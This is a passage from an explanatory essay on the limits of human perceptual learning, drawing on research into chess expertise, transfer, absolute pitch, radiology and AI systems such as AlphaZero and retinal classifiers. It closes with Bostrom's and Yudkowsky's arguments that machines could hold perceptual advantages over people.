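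The amount of practice alone probably does not explain why chess and radiology have produced less specialised brain regions than reading, since chess masters and radiologists also practise for years. One possible reason is that reading always turns one kind of pattern into language, whereas a chess player has to identify pieces, grasp their layout and judge what they can do, which may require several regions at once. Another is age, since most readers start at about six and radiologists start as adults. Scans of chess players who began at different ages but had played for the same number of hours would help to separate the two explanations.

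## Where does human perceptual learning stop?

Several things could keep a skill such as chess or radiology from becoming as specialised as reading. Experts may take too long to store patterns, learn skills that are too narrow, or be unable to relate enough things at once. They may also start too late, lack ability, or get poor feedback. The evidence is stronger for some of these limits than for others, and some have little to do with the brain.

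### The time needed to store patterns

If expertise depends on a large stock of patterns, the simplest possible limit is the time it takes to memorise them. CHREST, the computer model of chess memory, needs 8 seconds to learn a new chunk. The usual estimate for a master is 50,000 chunks, and the largest simulated net had 300,000:

50,000 × 8 s = 400,000 s ≈ 111 hours

300,000 × 8 s = 2,400,000 s ≈ 667 hours

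According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), chunking theory holds that an expert needs at least ten years to learn between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. At 8 seconds each, learning them would take between 22 and 222 hours. Even 222 hours is less than four minutes a day over ten years, so by the theory's figures, memorising accounts for very little of that time.

The calculation leaves out the time chunks take to grow. CHREST needs 2 seconds to add information to an existing chunk. If a player did this ten times per chunk, each chunk would take 28 seconds, and the totals would rise to about 390 hours for the smaller stock and 2,300 for the larger. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet found that players had practised for between about 3,000 and 23,600 hours before becoming masters. The larger total would be about a tenth of the slowest player's practice and three-quarters of the fastest player's.

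Several things could fill the remaining time. A player has to meet the patterns before learning them, and some useful ones turn up rarely. The 8-second figure also applies only if the player is attending to the right pattern and never forgets it. Recognising a pattern is of little use until the player has learned what to do with it. Players also have to practise search and learn to recognise patterns fast enough to have attention to spare. Nobody has measured how players' hours divide between these activities. Storage time is an unlikely bottleneck by this arithmetic, but only if human memory works roughly as CHREST does.

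People can also learn ways to store information faster. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a volunteer known as SF to repeat strings of digits. Over more than a year and a half, he went from repeating seven digits to repeating almost 80. He was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times, then arranged those times into larger groups.

### How narrow a trained skill stays

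SF's memory for letters hardly improved. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, treat this as typical, because the adaptations that make an expert efficient in one domain are often useless outside it. Some skill fails to transfer even within chess. In a study they describe, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, players who specialised in certain openings did about one standard deviation worse at both memory and problem solving on positions from other openings.

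Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability. But people who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess, so researchers have to check whether teaching people chess improves their other abilities. When Sala and Gobet pooled experiments with children, those taught chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on tests of thinking and school subjects, with a lead of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy.

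Most of the comparison groups had no new activity, so the lead could have come from the excitement of doing something new or from expecting to improve. In the only chess study that gave its comparison group another activity, the lead was 0.10. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later estimated the effect of chess at 0.13 before corrections. The estimate fell to 0.01 when they counted only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

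That last figure comes from only three samples, too few to rule out a small benefit. Better, though indirect, evidence comes from music lessons, video games, memory training and games that involve physical exercise. After Gobet and Sala made the same corrections for these, the average effects on loosely related skills were all between −0.03 and 0.02. Of the 142 samples, 139 came from activities other than chess. Chess would have to be an exception to have a large effect.

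*Near and far transfer* disputes Sala and Gobet's analysis of music. It reanalyses their data and finds a significant benefit of 0.234 standard deviations. Its main objection is that Sala and Gobet left out effects on closely related skills for the music groups but kept them for the active comparison groups. In sport, *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* also reaches a negative conclusion, but it isn't fully independent because it relies partly on a meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues.

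In 1901, long before this dispute, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded that skills carry over only as far as two tasks have elements in common. They had people practise marking words that contained particular letters, and the practice helped little with other words unless the new task shared some of the letters. A pawn formation and a shadow on a lung have almost nothing in common, so a chess master who wanted to read X-rays would have to start again. If each domain takes about ten years, a person can acquire new representations in only about four domains in a working life.

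### How many variables people can relate at once

Some problems are hard even though every part is familiar. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) takes this example from the psychologist John Sweller. Five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, so what day is tomorrow? The answer takes three short steps on paper. If today is t, then t − 2 + 5 is Friday, so t + 3 is Friday. Today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Solving it mentally is frustrating because none of the days means anything until the person has related it to the others.

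Halford and colleagues measure this difficulty by how many variables a person has to consider together because the effect of each depends on the others. A person who chooses a restaurant according to how much money they have is relating two variables. If the importance of the occasion changes how much of the money they are willing to spend, there are three, and if hunger changes the effect of both, there are four. Halford and colleagues propose that people can handle at most about four at once, though the limit is soft and varies between people.

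Halford and three colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading the kind of graph in the experiment. Each problem gave participants a bar graph of made-up data and an incomplete description, which they had to complete to match the graph. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, the difference between carrot and chocolate cakes would itself depend on another variable, such as icing.

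Each extra variable doubles the number of bars, so larger problems might be harder just because there is more to look at. To control for this, the researchers compared one three-way problem with two separate two-way problems that had the same total number of bars. They made similar comparisons at higher levels. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) gives an example of what participants said about four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

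Halford told the university that people would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which measured what 30 people could work out from unfamiliar graphs. The evidence for a limit near four is fairly good, since studies of visual scanning and memory also suggest that people process about four items in parallel. The number depends on how variables are counted. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction has four variables, while the 2005 experiment counts four variables in a four-way interaction.

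Halford and colleagues think that practice lets people fit more into each of the four places without raising the limit. Speed, for instance, relates distance and time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number. Physics students can then use speed as one variable in acceleration, and acceleration as one variable in force, without relating more than four things at once. But the relations inside a chunk become inaccessible. A dial doesn't show what happens to speed if the distance rises by 20% and the time falls by 20%. To find that speed rises by half (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5), a person has to go back to treating speed, distance and time as separate variables.

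Phillips and Niki (2006), in *Sensitivity to effective relational complexity in the occipitoparietal lobe*, use words to illustrate how a pair can become a single item. Someone who reads "black ball, black mail, foot ball" as pairs needs both halves to identify each item, but someone who reads blackball, blackmail and football has only three words to remember. To study this kind of learning, they trained eight people for two weeks to recognise 48 pairs of unfamiliar shapes. Participants then saw lists of three pairs and judged whether a further pair had been on the list. In the simpler lists, any one shape identified its pair, while in the more complex lists people generally needed both shapes.

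Participants became faster and more accurate with training, but three to four months later their performance had returned to its starting level. List complexity did not reliably affect accuracy or speed at any stage, probably because both kinds of list were well within the limit of four. The experiment therefore can't show whether practice raises the limit. It does show that people can quickly lose new units they don't use, which is another reason storing patterns once may not be enough.

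Halford and colleagues exempt vision and other processes that they attribute to Fodor's mental modules from the limit of four. These modules have a higher capacity but work only on their own kind of input. Recognising a face, for instance, depends on the relations between many features, which nobody has to work out four at a time. So if practice could build a new mental module, or something close to one, the limit would not apply inside it. The experiment with graphs shows where deliberate reasoning fails, but not where trained perception does. Researchers could test that by training people for months on five-way graphs and then showing them new ones too briefly for any reasoning.

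### Starting as an adult

A critical period is a stage of development during which experience has an effect that later experience cannot match. Absolute pitch is a good test of whether such periods restrict perceptual learning. People who have it can name a musical note without hearing another note for comparison, much as other people name colours. The ability is rare, and most people who have it began music lessons as young children.

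In 2006 Diana Deutsch and colleagues tested students at music conservatories in Beijing and in Rochester, New York. Among those who had started lessons at four or five, about 60% of the Chinese students had absolute pitch, compared with about 14% of the American students who did not speak a tone language. Among those who had started at eight or nine, the figures were 42% and zero. Starting age clearly mattered, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so the Chinese students may have had relevant practice since infancy, although genetic differences could also have contributed.

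Training studies are more informative because they don't depend on who happened to start early. In 2014 Ayako Sakakibara reported on 24 Japanese children aged two to six who learned to identify chords. Two dropped out, and the other 22 acquired absolute pitch. In 2020 Yetta Kwailing Wong and colleagues reported three experiments in which 43 adults practised naming notes for 12 to 40 hours. Six (14%) learned to name all 12 notes with at least 90% accuracy, which is comparable to people who have had the ability since childhood. The improvement lasted for at least one to three months.

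In a smaller study from 2019, Stephen Van Hedger and colleagues trained adults for eight weeks. The best learner passed every test of absolute pitch and still did so four months later. Wong's group set a stricter standard in 2025 by requiring fast answers as well as correct ones, since a slow answer might come from comparing the note with a remembered one. After eight weeks of online training, 12 musicians could name an average of about seven notes within about two seconds and with at least 90% accuracy. Two could name all 12 notes.

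These results count against a critical period that closes completely. Children may still have a large advantage, though they were trained and tested differently from the adults. The adult studies were small, and their volunteers may have been unusually motivated or musical. We also don't know whether the successful adults hear notes as effortlessly as people who learned in childhood, or whether they would keep the ability for years. The same doubt applies to the Japanese speakers who improved at telling /r/ from /l/.

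### What practice leaves unexplained

Ericsson argued that deliberate practice, meaning effortful activity designed to improve performance, could explain nearly all differences between experts, apart from the effect of body size in some sports. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this by pooling 88 studies. As Ullén and colleagues report, practice explained these shares of the differences in performance:

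| Field | Share of differences that practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | 1% |

The figures describe differences in skill between people, most of whom had practised. They don't mean that practice supplies only a quarter of a chess player's skill, since someone who had never played would have none. The unexplained part includes errors in people's memories of how much they practised, as well as differences in starting age and quality of practice, so it isn't all talent.

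Ericsson objected that many of the studies counted activities that were not really deliberate practice. Ullén and colleagues reply that the objection is fair only if everyone agrees beforehand which activities count. Otherwise a defender of the theory could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying the practice was the wrong kind.

Studies have also found direct evidence that ability matters. Among Austrian tournament players, general intelligence correlated with chess rating at 0.35, so it accounted for about 12% of the variance in rating. Miriam Mosing and colleagues used twins to study how well people tell melodies, rhythms and pitches apart. People who had practised music more were slightly better at this, but among identical twins, who share their genes and upbringing, the twin who had practised more was no better than the other. Ordinary music practice therefore seems to have done little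 for this ability. The twins had not been trained specifically in it, though, so the study doesn't show whether such training would work.

In *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection in chest radiographs* (2018), Mackenzie Sunday, Edwin Donnelly and Isabel Gauthier tested how well radiologists and people without radiological training found lung nodules in X-rays. Experience explained about 50% of the differences in performance. Intelligence and general object-recognition ability, the skill of telling unfamiliar objects apart, explained another 15%. Experience probably explains far more here than in Macnamara's studies of professions because the sample included people with no experience at all. Among radiologists with similar careers, experience would explain less, and ability might account for a larger share of what remains.

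The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argued that practice reduces the influence of cognitive ability on consistent tasks, which people can make automatic, but not on tasks that keep presenting new problems. Studies of skilled typists support his view, since they found no effect of cognitive ability on performance. Finding lung nodules seems to fall in between, because the target is fairly consistent but every chest is different.

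### Feedback and weak signals

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their views differed so much. One of their cases was a fire commander who, without knowing why, ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. In another, the young Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues felt sure of their judgements, but results from the training school showed that their predictions were little better than guesses.

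Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, so that the cues indicate what will happen. They don't have to indicate it with certainty. A poker player can learn to bet well because the odds are stable, even though they will still lose many hands. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn the cues. An expert's confidence isn't a reliable sign that their intuition is right, because people feel confident whether or not these conditions hold.

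Chess meets both conditions well, because the rules never change and players often find out quickly when they have made a bad move. Macnamara's analysis also found that practice explains more of the variation in performance in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones. Radiology is harder because radiologists get less feedback. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) points out that anaesthetists usually see the effects of what they do at once, while radiologists learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses or the abnormalities they miss. A screening radiologist who overlooks a cancer may hear about it years later or never.

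Perceptual learning modules remove this obstacle by giving the answer within seconds, which probably helps explain why students trained on tissue slides or heart recordings improve in an hour or two. But prompt feedback did little for the novices who rated 6,500 mammograms, probably because the signal was so weak.

An image contains a fixed amount of information about whether a woman will develop cancer, which limits d′ however much a viewer practices. An ideal observer is a hypothetical viewer who uses all the information in an image. In simple laboratory tasks, vision scientists can calculate how well an ideal observer would do and measure how far people fall short. Nobody can do this for mammograms, because nobody has a full description of how healthy and cancerous breasts differ. A low score may therefore mean that the viewer needs more training or that the image contains little more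 information to use.

### Which limits belong to the brain

A limit on perceptual learning comes from the brain if more and better training would not move it. The evidence supports only a few such limits.

| Possible limit | What sets it | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Storage time | Probably not a limit in chess | Moderate, as it depends on one model |
| Narrow transfer | The brain, but its main cost is the years needed for each domain | Strong in general, thin for chess itself |
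| Variables related at once | The brain, for deliberate reasoning | Fairly strong near four, untested for trained perception |
| Starting age | Partly the brain | Strong for an advantage to children, weak for a complete cut-off |
| Ability | Partly the brain | Strong that it matters, weak on how much |
| Poor feedback | Training | Good |
| Weak signal | The image | Certain in principle, but unmeasured for mammograms |

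Limited training may help explain why people lack other visual skills as automatic as reading. Readers start young, practise almost daily and keep meeting the same letters in the same roles. They also get immediate feedback, because a misread word often spoils the sense of the sentence. Hardly anyone practises another visual skill under such good conditions, so the lack of other skills this automatic is weak evidence that the brain can't support them.

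## What have machines learned to perceive, and can people learn it from them?

When a machine reads an image better than people do, the image must contain information that people aren't using, though they may not be able to learn to use it. Machines have found such information in chess positions, photographs of the eye and mammograms, and researchers have tried to teach some of it to people.

### Chess without search

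A policy network is a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move using only the position. A program can play without search by always making the most probable move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives an example from an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves is checkmate. The network gave that move a probability of 68.7% and gave 26.6% to a check that does not end the game, so it would have played the mate.

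The best policy networks come from programs that do search. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without ever seeing a human game. It improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and by a second output, the value, which estimates who will win.
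2. The network trains on these games. It learns to predict which moves the search favoured and how each game ended.
3. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from.

The network therefore learns to immediately propose a move that the program previously had to search for. A master who recognises a move he once had to work out may have learned it in a similar way.

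In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess with almost no search. Their largest model had 270 million adjustable parameters and learned from the judgements of a strong chess program. It assessed the position after each legal move and played the move it rated best, without considering the opponent's replies. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that included this model and a newer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Each pair of programs played 200 games.

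| Network | How it chose a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Best position after one move | 2299 |
| Leela | Most probable move | 2374 |
| Leela | Best position after one move | 2466 |

Each rating is uncertain by nearly 40 points. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the Leela network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points over the original, with a margin of error of about eight. They warn that even this small gain is probably an overestimate, because they picked the best of many versions.

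These ratings don't translate directly into human ones. Ruoss's model reached 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, 596 points higher than its rating in a tournament of chess programs. Miłosz and colleagues therefore describe such networks as master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the Leela network won all five games against a person rated above 2100. This result fits the tournament rating of 2374 but doesn't support a higher one, because a player with that rating would win five in a row against a 2100 player about 39% of the time if there were no draws.

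Search makes a chess network play much better. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a smaller network that reached a rating of 1658 using its policy alone and 3251 when it could examine 100,000 continuations per move, which took under five seconds on a home computer's graphics card. The returns diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points.

Kellman and Massey wrote in 2013 that a grandmaster sometimes beat the best chess program. That already overstated grandmasters' chances, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the program Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026. If that scale matched the human one, which it does only roughly, a grandmaster rated 2800 could expect less than one point from 100 games against Stockfish. But Stockfish uses search,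 and without it the best networks are probably weaker than the best grandmasters, who are allowed to search.

### What the network works out in one pass

The Leela network's success at checkmate puzzles shows where its recognition begins to fail. A puzzle counted as solved only if the most probable move was right at every step:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
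| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solved more than half of the five-move mates this way, but it may not have done so by recognition in the ordinary sense. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that an earlier Leela network represented good moves several steps ahead while it processed a single position. A network that does this carries out something like a short calculation inside one pass. Recognition and search are therefore hard to separate in the network, as they are in human players.

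When the base network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. Other researchers found that a smaller Leela network often computed a winning move in its middle layers, but its last layers then replaced it with a safer one.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by about 260 points. It had learned to find winning tricks at the expense of ordinary play. Perceptual learning modules for people could have a similar weakness, because they too reward success on a narrow set of selected cases. If so, a higher score in the module would overstate how much the learner had improved, and the score could even rise while their overall skill fell.

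Part of the Leela network's strength came from its design. Monroe and colleagues represented the board as 64 squares and let the network adjust, for each position, which squares influence each other. In one example, part of the network's calculation for a white rook emphasised important pieces, and another part emphasised squares a rook's move away. Together they identified a pinned black knight, which could not safely move. In small test versions, this design rated 83 points higher than one that gave each square a fixed label. A designer can build the geometry of a domain into a network, while a human player has to learn chess with a visual system that evolved for other things.

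What AlphaZero learns about chess overlaps heavily with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although its training did not reward playing like a person. People could therefore probably understand at least some of what AlphaZero has learned that they haven't.

### A sign of sex in the eye

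Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, provide a clearer case of information that experts had missed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks to estimate the risk of heart disease from these photographs. The networks could also predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference between the sexes. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.1. Its network correctly identified sex in 78.6% of photographs from another source.

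Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then tried to find out what a network was using and teach it to doctors. They used the network to suggest nine differences between male and female eyes, and five held up when tested on new photographs. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract from the same team, lists the five. Male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, more points where vessels meet, and more branches. Vessels also covered a larger area of the upper retina on the side towards the temple, and the region around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

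Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling sex from retinal photographs, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. After learning the new features, the ophthalmologists improved by an effect size of 2.63, which is very large. This effect size doesn't show how many photographs they classified correctly. If their scores had a standard deviation of six percentage points, the average would have risen by about 16 points, from 50% to 66%. The non-experts also improved, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

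The doctors did poorly before training even though they usually know a patient's sex when they examine the eye. In effect, they had seen thousands of labelled examples without learning to tell sex from the retina. Shiu and Pashler's observers also failed to improve on a feature that their task did not require. Tanaka and Philibert's *The Expertise of Perception* reports that bird and dog experts list many more features than novices do for particular species or breeds, but only in their own domain. People seem to learn the distinctions they regularly need to make, and eye doctors don't need to work out a patient's sex from the retina.

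The doctors probably learned new rules more than a new way of seeing. The researchers told them what to look for, much as one page of instructions taught students to sort chicks. Each feature differs only on average between male and female eyes, so the two groups must overlap, and a person who uses all five features may still miss much of what the network uses. Researchers could instead show people thousands of photographs and give only the correct answer after each one. DiGirolamo and colleagues point out that people can learn a visual category this way without being able to explain it. If trainees could then tell male from female eyes after a half-second view, they would have something closer to a radiologist's first impression.

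### AI readers of mammograms

Reading mammograms is a harder test, because radiologists already look for the signs that matter. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious places. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest.

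In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The share of healthy women called back was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Results reported in 2026 showed that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which can mean that the screening missed something, compared with 1.76 without AI. That difference could easily be chance, but the results are good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

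The extra cancers came from the same kind of images, so standard reading had been missing usable information. But the trial compared two ways of organising the work, not a machine with a radiologist. It also didn't test whether the radiologists became better at reading mammograms without the program, so they may have learned from its marks or come to rely on them.

Other programs estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer. Adam Yala and colleagues tested one, called Mirai, on mammograms from seven hospitals. Given two women, it assigned the higher risk to the one who developed cancer sooner 75% to 84% of the time, depending on the hospital. Radiologists who glimpsed mammograms with no visible sign of cancer had an AUC of only 0.56, but Mirai's test was easier because it included women whose cancer was already visible.

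Such a program might still help train people. The novices who rated 6,500 mammograms might have learned more if it had first shown them the images with the strongest signal. If people still failed to learn, the limit would more likely be in the viewer than in the image.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task.

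Each layer of AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layer Schut and colleagues relied on most. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, just as the decision unit in the stripes model adds up the activity of its detectors. A concept vector is the list of weights.

To find the weights, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero's search then provided a best line of play from each position and some inferior lines. If a concept explains why AlphaZero prefers the best line, its weighted sum should be higher along that line. The method therefore looks for the vector v that solves this problem:

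minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the best line, z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a worse line, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which leaves a simple concept. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. As written, the condition also allows every weight to be zero, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two lines' weighted sums.

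A layer with only three numbers and a minimum gap of 1 shows how the method works:

| | Best line | Inferior line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) |
| After two moves | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 4) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 against 1 after one move and 3 against 1 after two, so it meets the condition. The vector (1, −1, 0) also meets it, with gaps of 1 and 3, but its weights have a total size of 2 instead of 1, so the method chooses (1, 0, 0). The third number is the largest throughout, but it gets no weight because it is the same on both lines.

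If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. The full version also compares the best line with worse lines that branch off after a few moves.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues removed these in two stages.

The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept separates AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on others. A comparison student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. Requiring that the student not already know the concept eliminated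 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty test compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. Schut and colleagues fed both sets through the network and found the main patterns in its activity for each. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always described it better than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both tests.

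The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but it doesn't show that no person knows the concept. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but rarely reach positions where it applies.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had held or then held a world championship title. In an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, put one player's rating between 2600 and 2700 and the others' between 2700 and 2800. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

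1. The player chose a move in each puzzle without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
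| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, but the evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since a player can only gain or lose whole puzzles, these counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If rises and falls were equally likely, the ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

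A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control, although the study compared the student networks with a group trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may simply have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They argue that top players already look for such moves, which is plausible but untested. A player who has just missed 12 puzzles out of 12 has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next 12, whatever the concept. The study could have tested for priming by also giving each grandmaster new puzzles on concepts they had not studied. If they had improved only on the studied concepts, priming could not explain the gain.

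One concept illustrates what there was to learn from AlphaZero. In a puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

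Every part of this plan is familiar to strong players, including the provocation. The combination is unusual, and so is the low priority that AlphaZero gives to keeping the queen. In another concept, AlphaZero put space and active pieces ahead of winning back a pawn. One grandmaster found the right move for that concept in the first phase but rejected AlphaZero's move in the last phase because it let the opponent try to stay a pawn ahead. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules early, such as "bring the king to safety", and apply them too widely, while AlphaZero's priorities vary more with the position.

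If that is right, AlphaZero and the grandmasters use much the same features but weight them differently, which is closer to the reweighting in Petrov and colleagues' model than to the growth of new detectors. The players' comments in the last phase fit this idea. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, as if they saw the option but did not yet trust it.

The study cannot show whether the grandmasters came to see positions differently. They had time to analyse each puzzle in depth, so a correct answer could come from deliberately searching newly suggested lines. Showing the positions for five seconds and asking for a move would be a better test of perception, and repeating it months later would show whether the learning lasted.

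### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years, rather than a few hours, to learn from machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Professionals at first thought that its move 37 in the second game might be an operator's mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, explaining the move. It was a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver says that players now regard the move as reasonable.

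He also describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that players have refined over a very long time. During 40 days of teaching itself, it rediscovered the sequences that people play, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals have since studied the new sequences and use them in top competitions.

Silver is describing his own project's influence, but independent data also show a change. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a strong Go program to judge the moves. Decisions became significantly better after programs surpassed people. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these novel moves were better than earlier ones.

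The timing fits the idea that players learned from machines, but it can't show what they learned. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after a strong Go program became publicly available, and found that quality improved most early in the game. Openings are the part players can best prepare by memorising sequences, so gains concentrated there suggest that players mainly added new patterns and dropped some old rules. This is real learning, and new joseki may eventually become chunks that players recognise at a glance. Equally large gains in the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat, would be better evidence that professionals had learned to see the board as the machines do.

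## Is the limit on human perceptual learning the advantage an AI would have?

Go professionals have adopted many of AlphaGo Zero's openings, but nobody knows whether they could learn its way of representing the board. If people cannot learn some representations however long they train, a machine that had those representations would keep its lead. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argued for an advantage of this kind before AlphaZero existed.

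### Bostrom's missing talents and Yudkowsky's sense for code

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

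To explain quality, Bostrom points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal. Such cases suggest that some talents need specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. So there may be talents that nobody has because no human brain contains the circuitry for them, but that a system could have even with no more computing power than a brain.

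Later in the chapter, Bostrom applies this to perception. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easy while textbook geometry feels hard, because the brain has dedicated machinery that handles vision without effort or attention. He thinks music, language and social understanding have similar support. A machine with such support for engineering, programming or business strategy would have big advantages over people, who have to rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for them. He lists this alongside speed, memory and copying, but doesn't estimate how much each would contribute.

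Yudkowsky (2002) proposed in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that a mind with a sensory modality for code, meaning a sense that works on programs as vision works on light, might outdo human programmers even "with relatively primitive general intelligence". Humans have no such sense, so they rely on abstract reasoning and software tools. *Sensory modality for code*, an online post about the idea, compares it to robot soccer, where a camera above the field supplies only raw signals and the system has to find the ball and the robots in them.

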